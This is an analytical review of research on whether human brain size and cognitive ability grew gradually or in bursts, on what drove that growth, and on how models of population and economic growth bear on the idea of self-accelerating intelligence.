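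Tattersall and colleagues favour the view that human brain size grew in jumps. In eastern Africa, skulls from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth, and if anything the later adults have smaller brains. Then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears about 600,000 years ago with a much larger brain. The clearest exception is on Java, where *Homo erectus* brains grew from an average of 917 millilitres at the older site of Sangiran to 1,148 at Ngandong, perhaps a million years later. They suggest that the Ngandong skulls may belong to a separate species, in which case even this trend would weaken.

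Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested six patterns of change against fossils from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. Gradual growth was by far the best fit for hominins as a whole. But the average for a whole group can also rise because a small-brained species dies out, even if brains don't grow in any species. When Du and colleagues separated these effects, growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the total if they divided the fossils into few species, and 64 percent if they divided them into many. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones disappearing, as *Paranthropus* did in eastern Africa about 1.4 million years ago.

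Du and colleagues then asked whether steady natural selection could have produced the growth within lineages. Selection as strong as biologists typically measure in living populations would have enlarged brains by about 20 percent every 300,000 years. Real growth was slower in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Three million years at the predicted rate would have multiplied brain size more than sixfold, to about 2,800 millilitres. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by pauses or random drift too short for the fossils to reveal. Selection may not have acted on brain size directly. In the model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), brains expand as a side effect of selection on other traits.

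Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case against jumps in brain size in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. Using 285 skulls, they separated the trend over time within each species from any trend between species, allowing for body mass and how the species were related. Relative brain size grew within species, but they found no significant trend over time between species. Growth was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later ones and fastest in Neanderthals.

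The weakest part of this analysis is the body mass data, which were missing for 184 of the 285 skulls. Püschel and colleagues filled the gaps with random draws from plausible values and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Their result also held when they merged or reassigned disputed species, which matters because much of Tattersall's argument depends on where one species ends and another begins.

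Other work supports parts of their conclusion. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that models in which relative brain size evolved at an accelerating rate fitted hominins better than models without acceleration. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) studied 4,679 animal species and traced the large-scale relationship between brain and body size to patterns within species. That makes brain growth within hominin species less surprising, though it doesn't show how fast the growth happened.

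Gingerich's analysis explains much of the disagreement. When he grouped the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, which is about as precisely as researchers can date them, he found four phases:

| Phase | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | Growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago | Little change |
| 700,000 to 10,000 years ago | Growth |

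With 50,000-year intervals, the growth phases no longer looked different from random change, and with 200,000-year intervals, the plateaus looked random instead. A single line through all the data makes the whole period look like steady growth. Researchers who choose different timescales can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same skulls.

The choice matters less for speed. If all the growth took place in Gingerich's two growth phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, brains would have doubled about every 760,000 years during those phases, which is growth of 0.002 percent per generation. If African brains went from the 825 millilitres of *Homo ergaster* to the 1,227 of *Homo heidelbergensis* in only 100,000 years, they would still have grown by only about 0.01 percent per generation, even though the change would look like a dramatic jump on a chart.

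### Ability without extra volume

Brains could have become better without becoming larger. Tattersall and colleagues call the invention of stone tools arguably the most important mental advance in human evolution, yet australopith brains did not grow in response to it. Larger brains and new behaviour coincide better in *Homo heidelbergensis*. The earliest throwing spears, built shelters and stone tools fixed to handles that archaeologists have found date from the time of this species.

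Endocasts show that the brain's shape and size changed at different times. Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues reported in 2021 that early *Homo* still had apelike frontal lobes, and that a more human arrangement appeared between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. By then, some small-brained hominins had left Africa. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that *Homo sapiens* from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago, but longer and lower than ours. The rounded modern shape developed gradually and was complete only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Researchers don't know whether the rounder shape improved thinking.

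Language could have changed what people could do much faster than their anatomy changed. Tattersall and colleagues think that *Homo sapiens* had a brain capable of language from the start, at least 230,000 years ago, but that people invented language only around 100,000 years ago. They compare this to birds, whose ancestors had feathers long before they flew. They think language let people break experience into symbols and recombine them to imagine how things might be, and that this change spread quickly because everyone already had the necessary brain.

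They also suggest that thinking in symbols needed less brain tissue, which would explain why human brains later shrank. The timing is a problem, because the people who painted the caves of Ice Age Europe lived tens of thousands of years after the proposed change and had the largest average brains in the table.

The date of 100,000 years is inferred from objects, because speech leaves no fossils. It is part of a longer dispute over "behavioural modernity", the habits that archaeologists use to recognise people who behaved like us, including art, ornaments, specialised tools and long-distance exchange. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that these habits appeared together around 50,000 years ago, probably because a genetic mutation had improved the brain. If he was right, ability rose abruptly while brain size stayed the same.

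In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that the habits had appeared one by one in Africa over more than 200,000 years. They argued that the change looked sudden because archaeologists had studied Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late and brought all the habits with them. Later finds have mostly supported this argument. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya were using pigment and obsidian from tens of kilometres away. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old.

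Genetic evidence also counts against a late mutation. By several estimates, the ancestors of living people had begun to separate into different populations more than 200,000 years ago, yet children from every population can learn any language. The simplest explanation is that the capacity for language existed before they separated. This doesn't refute Klein's proposal, because a later mutation could still have spread between populations that interbred.

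### What Neanderthals could do

Neanderthal brains were as large as those of *Homo sapiens* but had a different shape. If complex behaviour required the modern shape or a recent mutation, Neanderthals should not have shown it.

In Bruniquel Cave in France, someone broke off stalagmites and arranged them in large rings more than 300 metres from the entrance. Jacques Jaubert and colleagues dated the rings to about 176,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were the only hominins known in the region. The builders needed light and probably had to work together.

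Neanderthals also made tar from birch bark to use as glue. Archaeologists once took this as proof of careful planning, because the usual methods require heating bark with very little air. Patrick Schmidt and colleagues weakened that argument in 2019 by showing that usable tar collects on stones beside burning bark. But in 2023 they analysed two pieces of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany and concluded that the makers had used a more demanding underground method.

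The evidence that Neanderthals made art is less secure. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts on top of paintings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* is known to have reached Spain. Other researchers dispute the dates. Even if the dates are right, they would show only that Neanderthals painted simple signs and hand stencils, while *Homo sapiens* had painted a scene with a pig and humanlike figures on Sulawesi in Indonesia by at least 51,200 years ago.

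Genetic evidence hasn't settled the question either. People with a damaged copy of the FOXP2 gene have severe difficulty speaking, but Neanderthals had the same form of its protein as we do. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the usual modern form of another gene, *TKTL1*, leads to more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal form. But a few people alive today carry the Neanderthal form, so it must be compatible with modern human abilities.

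Neanderthals left fewer ornaments and images than the people who replaced them, which may reflect a difference in ability. But they also lived in small, scattered groups, and fewer people would have produced fewer inventions and fewer objects for archaeologists to find. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the objects alone.

Stone tools, apparently modern frontal lobes, large brains, beads and rounded skulls appeared at different times over about three million years, so they don't point to a single moment when human intelligence began. One of these changes may have mattered far more than the rest, but their order doesn't show which one.

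### Estimating the abilities of extinct primates

*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) estimated the general ability of 68 extinct primate species from their brain volumes. It used the relationship between brain volume and ability scores in 68 living species, where larger brains go with higher scores. Researchers had scored the living species by counting published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. The estimates suggest that ability evolved in bursts, with the largest increase coming after the human and gorilla lineages separated about 10 million years ago.

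The "explosion" in the title therefore lasted 10 million years. The extinct species' scores come from their brain volumes, so they are not independent evidence that ability rose. The method would also miss any species that became cleverer without a larger brain.

An earlier formula that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues describe makes the problem easy to see. In 1999, Michael Beran and colleagues tested how well living primates adapted when the rewarded choice in a learning task was switched. They then estimated the scores of extinct hominins from brain volume:

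score = 0.05 × volume in millilitres − 7.2

With the averages in the table above, Neanderthals score about 64, Ice Age *Homo sapiens* 68 and living people 59. *Homo floresiensis*, which made stone tools, scores 14, barely above a chimpanzee's 13. Few people would accept that our smaller skulls make us less flexible thinkers than our Ice Age ancestors. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that their scores agree closely with these, but for extinct species both sets of scores depend on the same skulls.

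### How short a burst could the record hide?

The average rate of brain growth is well established. Correcting a few dates or volumes would change the doubling time somewhat, but nothing could shorten the growth from three million years to three thousand. Short bursts of faster growth within that period are much harder to rule out.

Gingerich estimates that the date of a hominin fossil is typically off by 5 to 8 percent of its age. For a skull a million years old, that is 50,000 to 80,000 years, or 2,000 to 3,200 generations. The fossils would therefore look much the same whether a population's brains grew by a quarter in 1,000 years or in 50,000. Gingerich also inferred from the differences between fossils that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation. If every change had been an increase, brains would have doubled in under 1,200 years. The long-term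 rate was more than a thousand times lower, so the changes must have almost entirely cancelled out.

Even the average rate at which ability grew is unknown. Ability could have risen much faster than brain volume at some times and more slowly at others. Archaeology sets only a loose limit on how sudden such a rise could have been. In Europe, where the change in behaviour looks most abrupt, *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals overlapped for at least 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, before the Neanderthals disappeared.

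## Whether intelligence has ever driven its own growth

Skulls show how fast hominin brains grew, but not why. Growth counts as self-driven only if intelligence caused it and the gains sped up further growth. If a drying climate alone caused the human brain to triple in size, the tripling is weak evidence about what would happen if intelligence improved itself.

### Four degrees of self-driven growth

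Intelligence can take part in its own growth to four degrees, from not at all to completely.

| Degree | What makes intelligence grow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside selection | Climate or food favours cleverer animals | Long dry seasons favour animals that remember where to find water |
| Arms race | Clever rivals, predators or prey favour animals that are cleverer still | Apes that deceive others favour apes that can spot deception |
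| Feedback | Intelligence changes living conditions in ways that favour more intelligence | Teaching gives quick learners more to learn |
| Redesign | Intelligence deliberately improves its own machinery | A scientist improves the human brain, then uses a better brain to improve it again |

The label "externally driven" plainly fits outside selection, because droughts don't get harder to survive when animals get better at surviving them. The label is arguable for an arms race, in which animals put pressure on each other. If they belong to the same species, the species as a whole is driving its own growth. If they are predators and prey, only the two species taken together are driving their own growth.

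The label "externally driven" fits feedback even less well, because intelligence creates the selection pressure for more intelligence. But natural selection still produces the growth, by acting on mutations that nobody chose. Redesign is not externally driven at all, and repeated redesign is recursive self-improvement.

Dairy farming shows how feedback works on a simpler trait. Most adult mammals can't digest the sugar in milk, and neither could most early farmers. Once people kept cattle, gene variants that let adults digest it became useful and spread through Europe and parts of Africa and Asia within the past 10,000 years. Herding was a product of intelligence, and it unintentionally changed human genes. Cooking could have affected brains in a similar way by making it easier to get the energy a large brain needs.

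### Did the climate enlarge our brains?

The anthropologist Rick Potts proposed in the 1990s that repeated swings between wet and dry conditions in Africa favoured hominins with flexible behaviour. If that is the main reason their brains grew, the environment drove the growth rather than intelligence itself.

In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) tested several such ideas. They matched 166 brain-size estimates from the past million years to the reconstructed climate at each place and date. Brain size was related to plant growth and to long-term changes in rainfall, but both explained only a little of the variation. Brains were also larger where rainfall was steadier, which went against Potts's proposal. The result for body size was much clearer, with temperature explaining about 15 percent of the variation beyond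 what differences between species explained.

To test which effects they could detect, Will and colleagues also created 1,000 artificial sets of fossils with known climate effects. The method usually detected medium or strong effects of temperature, rainfall and plant growth on brain size, so it would probably have found such effects in the real fossils if they existed. It was poor at detecting effects of long-term variability, so Potts's proposal could still be right. The data also don't cover the earlier growth phase that Gingerich found between 2 and 1.5 million years ago.

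Even a strong correlation would not show that a variable climate made brains grow. As *Why did the human brain size evolve?* points out, brains that grew for some other reason might have allowed people to live in more variable places. Baboons also lived through the same African climate without their brains tripling in size, so climate can't be the whole explanation. At most, it favoured larger brains in animals that were already unusual in some way.

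The evidence for food is better. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size was consistently related to ecology, especially diet, though they also found some support for social life as a cause. But diet is an outside cause only if the animals' own inventions didn't change what they could eat.

### An energy budget for the brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get beyond correlations with a model of how a body spends its energy. At each age, a simulated woman divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills, and those skills bring in more energy by solving four kinds of problem:

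- **Ecological:** she works alone against nature, for example to find food.
- **Cooperative:** she and a partner work together against nature.
- **Individual competition:** she competes against one other person.
- **Group competition:** she and a partner compete against another pair.

The model then calculates the growth pattern that natural selection would favour. It uses measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs, so it predicts brain and body mass in kilograms. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of problems to see which mix would produce a human. The best was about 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent group competition, with almost no competition between individuals. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31 for women.

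In the model, ecological problems enlarged brains, while cooperation made them smaller because people could rely on a partner's skills instead of developing their own. These percentages therefore don't measure how much each factor contributed to brain growth.

Competition between individuals produced either smaller brains or large brains on bodies that were too small. When group competition was fairly common and cooperation was substantial, brain size could rise and fall in cycles or collapse. McElreath (2018) explains in the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution* why competition brings so little benefit. In an arms race, someone who gets better at outwitting rivals may gain nothing once the rivals have improved too, whereas getting better at finding food yields more food.

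This result seems to favor outside selection, but feedback may also have contributed. The model produced human-sized brains only when young people kept benefiting from additional skills as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, since a child surrounded by skilled adults doesn't run out of useful things to learn. If so, people solved the "ecological" problems with inherited knowledge, and the growth was partly due to feedback. However, the model doesn't include culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative.

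González-Forero's 2024 version follows brain size over evolutionary time. In this model, selection acts directly only on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility. Average brain mass still rises from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, because mutations that put more energy into the brain during childhood also tend to raise fertility later, when the resulting skills become useful. Growth stops when no available mutation can raise fertility further, even though selection still favours higher fertility. If each mutation takes 500 generations to spread, the process takes roughly three million years.

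The later paper *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compares these simulations with fossils. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* matches them fairly well. But simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and the brain size of simulated *Homo ergaster* rises and falls in a way the researchers call unrealistic. The match in adult brain size is also less impressive because the researchers chose the mix of problems to produce it. González-Forero accepts that the model shows why human brains could have grown, but doesn't show that they grew for this reason.

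### A social arms race

The best-known case for an arms race is the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis that our ancestors became cleverer by competing to outmanoeuvre one another. Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), simulated this in groups of 50 to 150. In their model, males compete for mates using strategies they invent or copy. Genes control how easily each brain learns a strategy and how many it can hold, and both abilities reduce the chance of surviving to adulthood.

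| Phase | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Males invent strategies, but nobody copies them | 5,000 to 25,000 generations |
| Cognitive explosion | Strategies and the ability to learn them increase together | 5,000 to 10,000 generations to reach high levels |
| Saturation | The costs of a large brain stop further growth in learning ability | Until conditions change |

The wait is long because neither ability is useful without the other. A male who learns easily but can't store any strategies is at a disadvantage, and so is one who has plenty of storage capacity but can't learn. Both abilities have to appear together by chance and last long enough for someone to copy a useful strategy. After that, more strategies make better brains more valuable, and better brains keep more strategies in circulation.

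Even the "explosion" would take 125,000 to 250,000 years at 25 years per generation. The strategies also became simpler on average, because simple ones spread faster and were easier to copy.

The saturation phase has two causes, and only the first is useful evidence about biology. Learning ability levelled off where the increase in deaths balanced the gain in mates. The number of strategies a brain could hold, however, rose close to a maximum that the researchers had set in advance. With a maximum of 64, brains reached an average of 57 strategies when the most successful males could mate with 20 females, and 47.5 when they could mate with five. That part of the plateau is therefore weak evidence of where real brains would have stopped.

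Gavrilets and Vose warn against applying their mating model directly to human history. Its result also conflicts with the failed arms races in González-Forero and Gardner's energy model. One likely reason is that in the energy model, clever rivals leave everyone with less energy to grow a brain. Competition can't deplete the group this way in the mating model, because the total number of offspring doesn't depend on how clever the males are.

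Other work supports parts of the idea. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated players with small neural networks that chose whether to cooperate. In the simulation, intelligent strategies created selection for still more intelligence. Predators and prey provide some evidence too. In 2015, Kotrschal's team put its large- and small-brained guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish, and the large-brained females survived better. An arms race would also require predators to evolve larger brains in response, which the experiment did not test.

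*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues that the simulated strategies could be any skills that are hard to learn, have to be copied accurately and help people reproduce, not just ways of winning mates. The same equations could therefore describe feedback among toolmakers who learn from one another.

### Brains and knowledge that enlarge each other

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models feedback directly. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual can work things out alone or learn from a parent, and may later learn from other adults. No individual can know more than its brain can hold.

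Without knowledge, a larger brain raises the risk of death before reproduction, from 25 percent at size 50 to 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk and lets a group support more members. A loop can then form in which more knowledge favours larger brains, and larger brains and groups build up more knowledge.

Most of the simulated species never entered this loop. It required several conditions at once:

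- **Accurate copying.** Starting from animals that learned only by themselves, copying had to be nearly perfect. If the ancestors already learned from one another, about 85 percent accuracy could be enough.
- **Clever ancestors.** Someone had to work out the first useful knowledge, because copying others is pointless when they know nothing. But if individuals were too good at learning alone, they had little reason to copy.
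- **Valuable knowledge.** What the animals learned had to improve survival enough to pay for a larger brain.
- **Fairly equal reproduction.** The loop was most likely when knowledgeable individuals had only slightly more offspring than others, as in a nearly monogamous species.

The last condition is almost the opposite of what Gavrilets and Vose found. In their model, males became cleverest when a few of them fathered most of the offspring. Fossils give only indirect evidence of how early hominins mated, so they can't easily show which model is closer to the truth.

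Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years, and brain size had usually stabilised by the end. The penalty for a brain without knowledge rises with the square of its size, so each enlargement needs more knowledge to offset it. They think real human brains ran into limits such as the difficulty of birth. Knowledge could keep growing after that because people divided it among specialists and spent longer in education. The loop can also reverse. If copying becomes less accurate or a group loses knowledge, selection favours smaller brains.

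The model reproduces some patterns in living animals. Brain size and group size correlated at 0.72 among simulated species that relied on social learning, compared with 0.42 among those that mostly learned alone. In real primates the correlation is about 0.5 to 0.6, while many other mammals show little or none. The match is encouraging, but biologists knew about these patterns before anyone built the model, and other explanations predict some of them too.

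### Why self-reinforcing growth can still be slow

The hominin record fits feedback reasonably well. Püschel's team found that brains grew faster in later species, as we would expect if gains helped produce further gains. But a steadily improving diet could have had the same effect. The oldest known stone tools are also about 1.3 million years older than the first growth phase in Gingerich's analysis, so if tools started a feedback loop, its effect on brain size took a very long time to appear.

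To see why a feedback loop can be hard to notice, suppose brains start out growing by 0.001 percent per generation, close to the real average for hominins. Without feedback, that rate stays the same, but with feedback it rises in proportion to brain size, reaching 0.002 percent once brains have doubled.

| Brain size compared with the start | Generations without feedback | Generations with feedback |
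|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40,500 | 33,300 |
| 2 times | 69,300 | 50,000 |
| 3 times | 109,900 | 66,700 |

Feedback reduces the time for brains to triple in size from about 2.7 million years to 1.7 million, which is still too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed. In the continuous equations described earlier, this kind of growth would become infinite after 100,000 generations. In real brains, energy needs and the demands of childhood would limit growth long before then.

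Growth can therefore be self-driven without being fast or unlimited. Feedback probably helped our brains grow, although no one has measured how much, and that growth did not resemble an intelligence explosion.

### Has a brain ever redesigned itself?

Yudkowsky argues that neither evolution nor culture ever rewrote the brain's own design in the way a self-improving machine could. He distinguishes the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but these animals almost never changed how natural selection works. He allows for a few important exceptions, none of them planned by any intelligence. Sexual reproduction, for example, combines genes from two parents and so changed the way evolution searches for improvements.

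In Yudkowsky's view, human culture follows the same pattern. Scientific discoveries lead to more discoveries, but the brains that make them have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. He accepts that writing and the scientific method improved how people think, but considers their effect on the brain shallow, since telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not turn them into scientists.

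Education is a good test of this claim because it raises measured intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. Well-educated people can also design better schools. But children don't inherit their parents' schooling, so each generation starts again with much the same kind of brain.

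Learning to read physically changes the brain. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who could read with adults who had never learned, and found that reading had altered how part of the visual cortex responds to written words, even in people who learned as adults. Culture can therefore rewire a brain, but it does so through a capacity for learning that the brain already had.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes poses a more serious challenge to Yudkowsky's distinction. She argues that people learn from their culture how to imitate and how to understand other minds, as well as facts and techniques. If she is right, some of the mechanisms of thought come from culture. But these abilities developed over many generations without anyone designing them, so they are a case of feedback.

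Drugs are a deliberate but weak attempt to improve the brain. In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. On the drugs, people put in more effort but chose less valuable sets of items on average. Some drugs do help tired people stay alert, but none is known to improve researchers enough for them to invent a stronger one.

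Selective breeding can change inherited ability. Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred two lines of rats, one from those that did well in a maze and one from those that did badly. After about seven generations the two lines' maze scores overlapped little, and further breeding added little. The "bright" rats were not better at every task. More importantly, Tryon directed the breeding, and his own intelligence stayed the same.

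People could in principle apply selection to themselves by choosing among embryos. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ would gain about 2.5 points over the average embryo. If every generation could repeat that gain, adding 15 points would take six generations, or 150 years. Embryo selection is deliberate, but it only chooses among gene variants that already exist.

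Gene editing comes closest to redesign. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, but he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. In 2019 Bing Su's team reported that they had given macaques extra copies of a human gene involved in brain development. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, and the five the team tested did better than ordinary macaques on a short-term memory task, although their brains were no larger.

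In that experiment, researchers deliberately altered the biology underlying another animal's intelligence. Intelligence still did not redesign itself, because the monkeys played no part in the research and the researchers' own brains were unchanged. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for every biological case so far. To complete the loop even once, people with edited brains would have to grow up and improve the editing, which would take decades, whereas AI systems already help to build AI.

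## Cumulative culture and economic growth

The brains of *Homo sapiens* have been about the same size for 300,000 years, yet in that time people went from making stone points to making computers. That makes cumulative culture the strongest candidate for fast, self-driven growth. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone. Researchers have tried to measure its growth through stone tools, population and economic output.

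### When tools outgrew individual invention

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date when toolmakers began to depend on inherited knowledge. They counted the steps, or "procedural units", in each way of making a stone tool. The sample included 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

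To estimate how complex toolmaking could get without inherited knowledge, researchers counted the steps in chimpanzee tool use, in the first attempts of people who had never worked stone, and in experiments that struck flakes at random. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports a baseline of one to six steps.

| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
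|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Toolmaking clearly exceeded the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. The longest sequence then grew from 7 steps to 18, doubling every 440,000 years on average. That is more than three times as fast as before, but still far too slow for any toolmaker to have noticed. Some of the rise may come from sampling, because the latest period includes tools from every inhabited continent, and a larger sample tends to contain a more extreme maximum. Brains were also growing at the time, so we can't attribute the upturn to culture alone.

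Other measures show a gentler rise. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts the levels of nested steps in toolmaking, and finds four in the earliest flake-making and six in a method from the late hand-axe period. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, scored 103 Stone Age practices by how learners would have had to acquire them, and found no abrupt change at any date. Demonstration combined with explanation became important about 400,000 years ago, and lessons divided into separate modules became common only after 75,000 years ago. The scores are partly a matter of judgement, since Colagè and d'Errico assigned them and changed about 12 percent after consulting specialists.

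Copying began long before any of this. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the first hand axes to about 1.75 million years ago, some 1.5 million years after the oldest known flakes. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make tools. If they never forgot, hominins passed on the same basic technique for over a million years without adding much to it. Any account of the human leap that relies on cultural transmission, such as the AI researcher Quintin Pope's, has to allow for this delay.

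### More people, more ideas, more people

Accumulated knowledge can speed up its own growth by increasing the population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) modelled this loop using two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people rise above subsistence, their numbers grow until they are poor again. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it, so a larger population benefits more from each idea.

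Let T be the level of technology and P the population. With a fixed amount of land,

output = T × P^a

where a is between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is output divided by P, or T × P^(a − 1). If a is 2/3, doubling the population cuts income per person by about 21 percent.

Under Malthus's assumption, population settles wherever income per person equals the subsistence level, c. Solving T × P^(a − 1) = c for P gives

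P = (T/c)^(1/(1 − a))

If a is 2/3, the exponent is 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology.

The second assumption makes the growth rate of technology equal to gP, where g stands for the inventiveness of one person. Putting the two together, population grows at the rate gP/(1 − a), so

dP/dt = kP², with k = g/(1 − a)

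The growth rate is k times the population, so the yearly increase is proportional to the population squared, and the population would become infinite in a finite time. In Kremer's data, k is about 0.5 percent a year for every billion people. A population of one billion would then reach two billion after 100 years, four billion after 150, eight billion after 175 and infinity after 200.

The result doesn't depend on the exact form of the second assumption. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population rises with P^(2/3), so population still grows faster than exponentially.

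Kremer compared the model with population estimates for the past million years. The doubling times below are calculated from his growth rates, each of which is an average over the period from one date in his data to the next.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 25,000 BCE | 3.3 | 0.003% | 22,000 years |
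| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Growth was uneven. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death, for example, stopped or reversed it for two centuries. But until the last few decades, larger populations grew faster over long periods.

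A second test uses regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the Ice Age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On nearby Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. However, larger landmasses also had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced much the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference.

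### Why the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population grows immediately to match every improvement in technology. Real populations can't, because children take years to grow up. As ideas came faster, population growth could not keep up, and income per person rose.

In Kremer's fuller model, people have more surviving children as they escape poverty, but fewer once they become richer still. When wages are high, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, and they spend more on educating each child. The acceleration therefore ends once it has made people rich enough to have fewer children.

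World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Von Foerster's team had joked in 1960 that our descendants would be "squeezed to death". Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Population is still growing, but the acceleration ended well before people ran out of food or space.

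The same change helps explain why output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although total world output had been accelerating for 10,000 years (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains this with models in which new ideas get harder to find, so even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population to look for them. As long as higher output led to a larger population, the number of inventors could grow faster than exponentially. Higher output no longer had this effect once richer people stopped having larger families.

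Davidson's question is whether AI could restore it. Extra output could pay for extra artificial workers, who wouldn't need 25 years to grow up.

### World output and the year 2047

Roodman applied similar reasoning to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 prices, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. A curve that passes close to most of the points becomes infinite in about 2047.

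Because history isn't smooth, Roodman then added random shocks to the model and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual figure for 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman calls this an "impossible future" and doesn't treat it as a forecast.

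He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking whether it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than 90 percent of the simulated values, so the Industrial Revolution, the sharpest acceleration in the series, was faster than earlier acceleration implied. The four figures since 1990 were all low, so the model also failed to predict the recent slowdown.

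*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) concludes instead that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth. Its evidence is that 1 divided by world output fell in a roughly straight line from 1000 to 1955, as it would if output grew with an exponent of 2. But recent output is so large that 1 divided by it is close to zero, so even a big change in recent centuries would be hard to see on such a chart. Roodman's test is better suited to detecting such a change. Both analyses find that recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts, and the 2015 paper describes this recent growth as roughly exponential.

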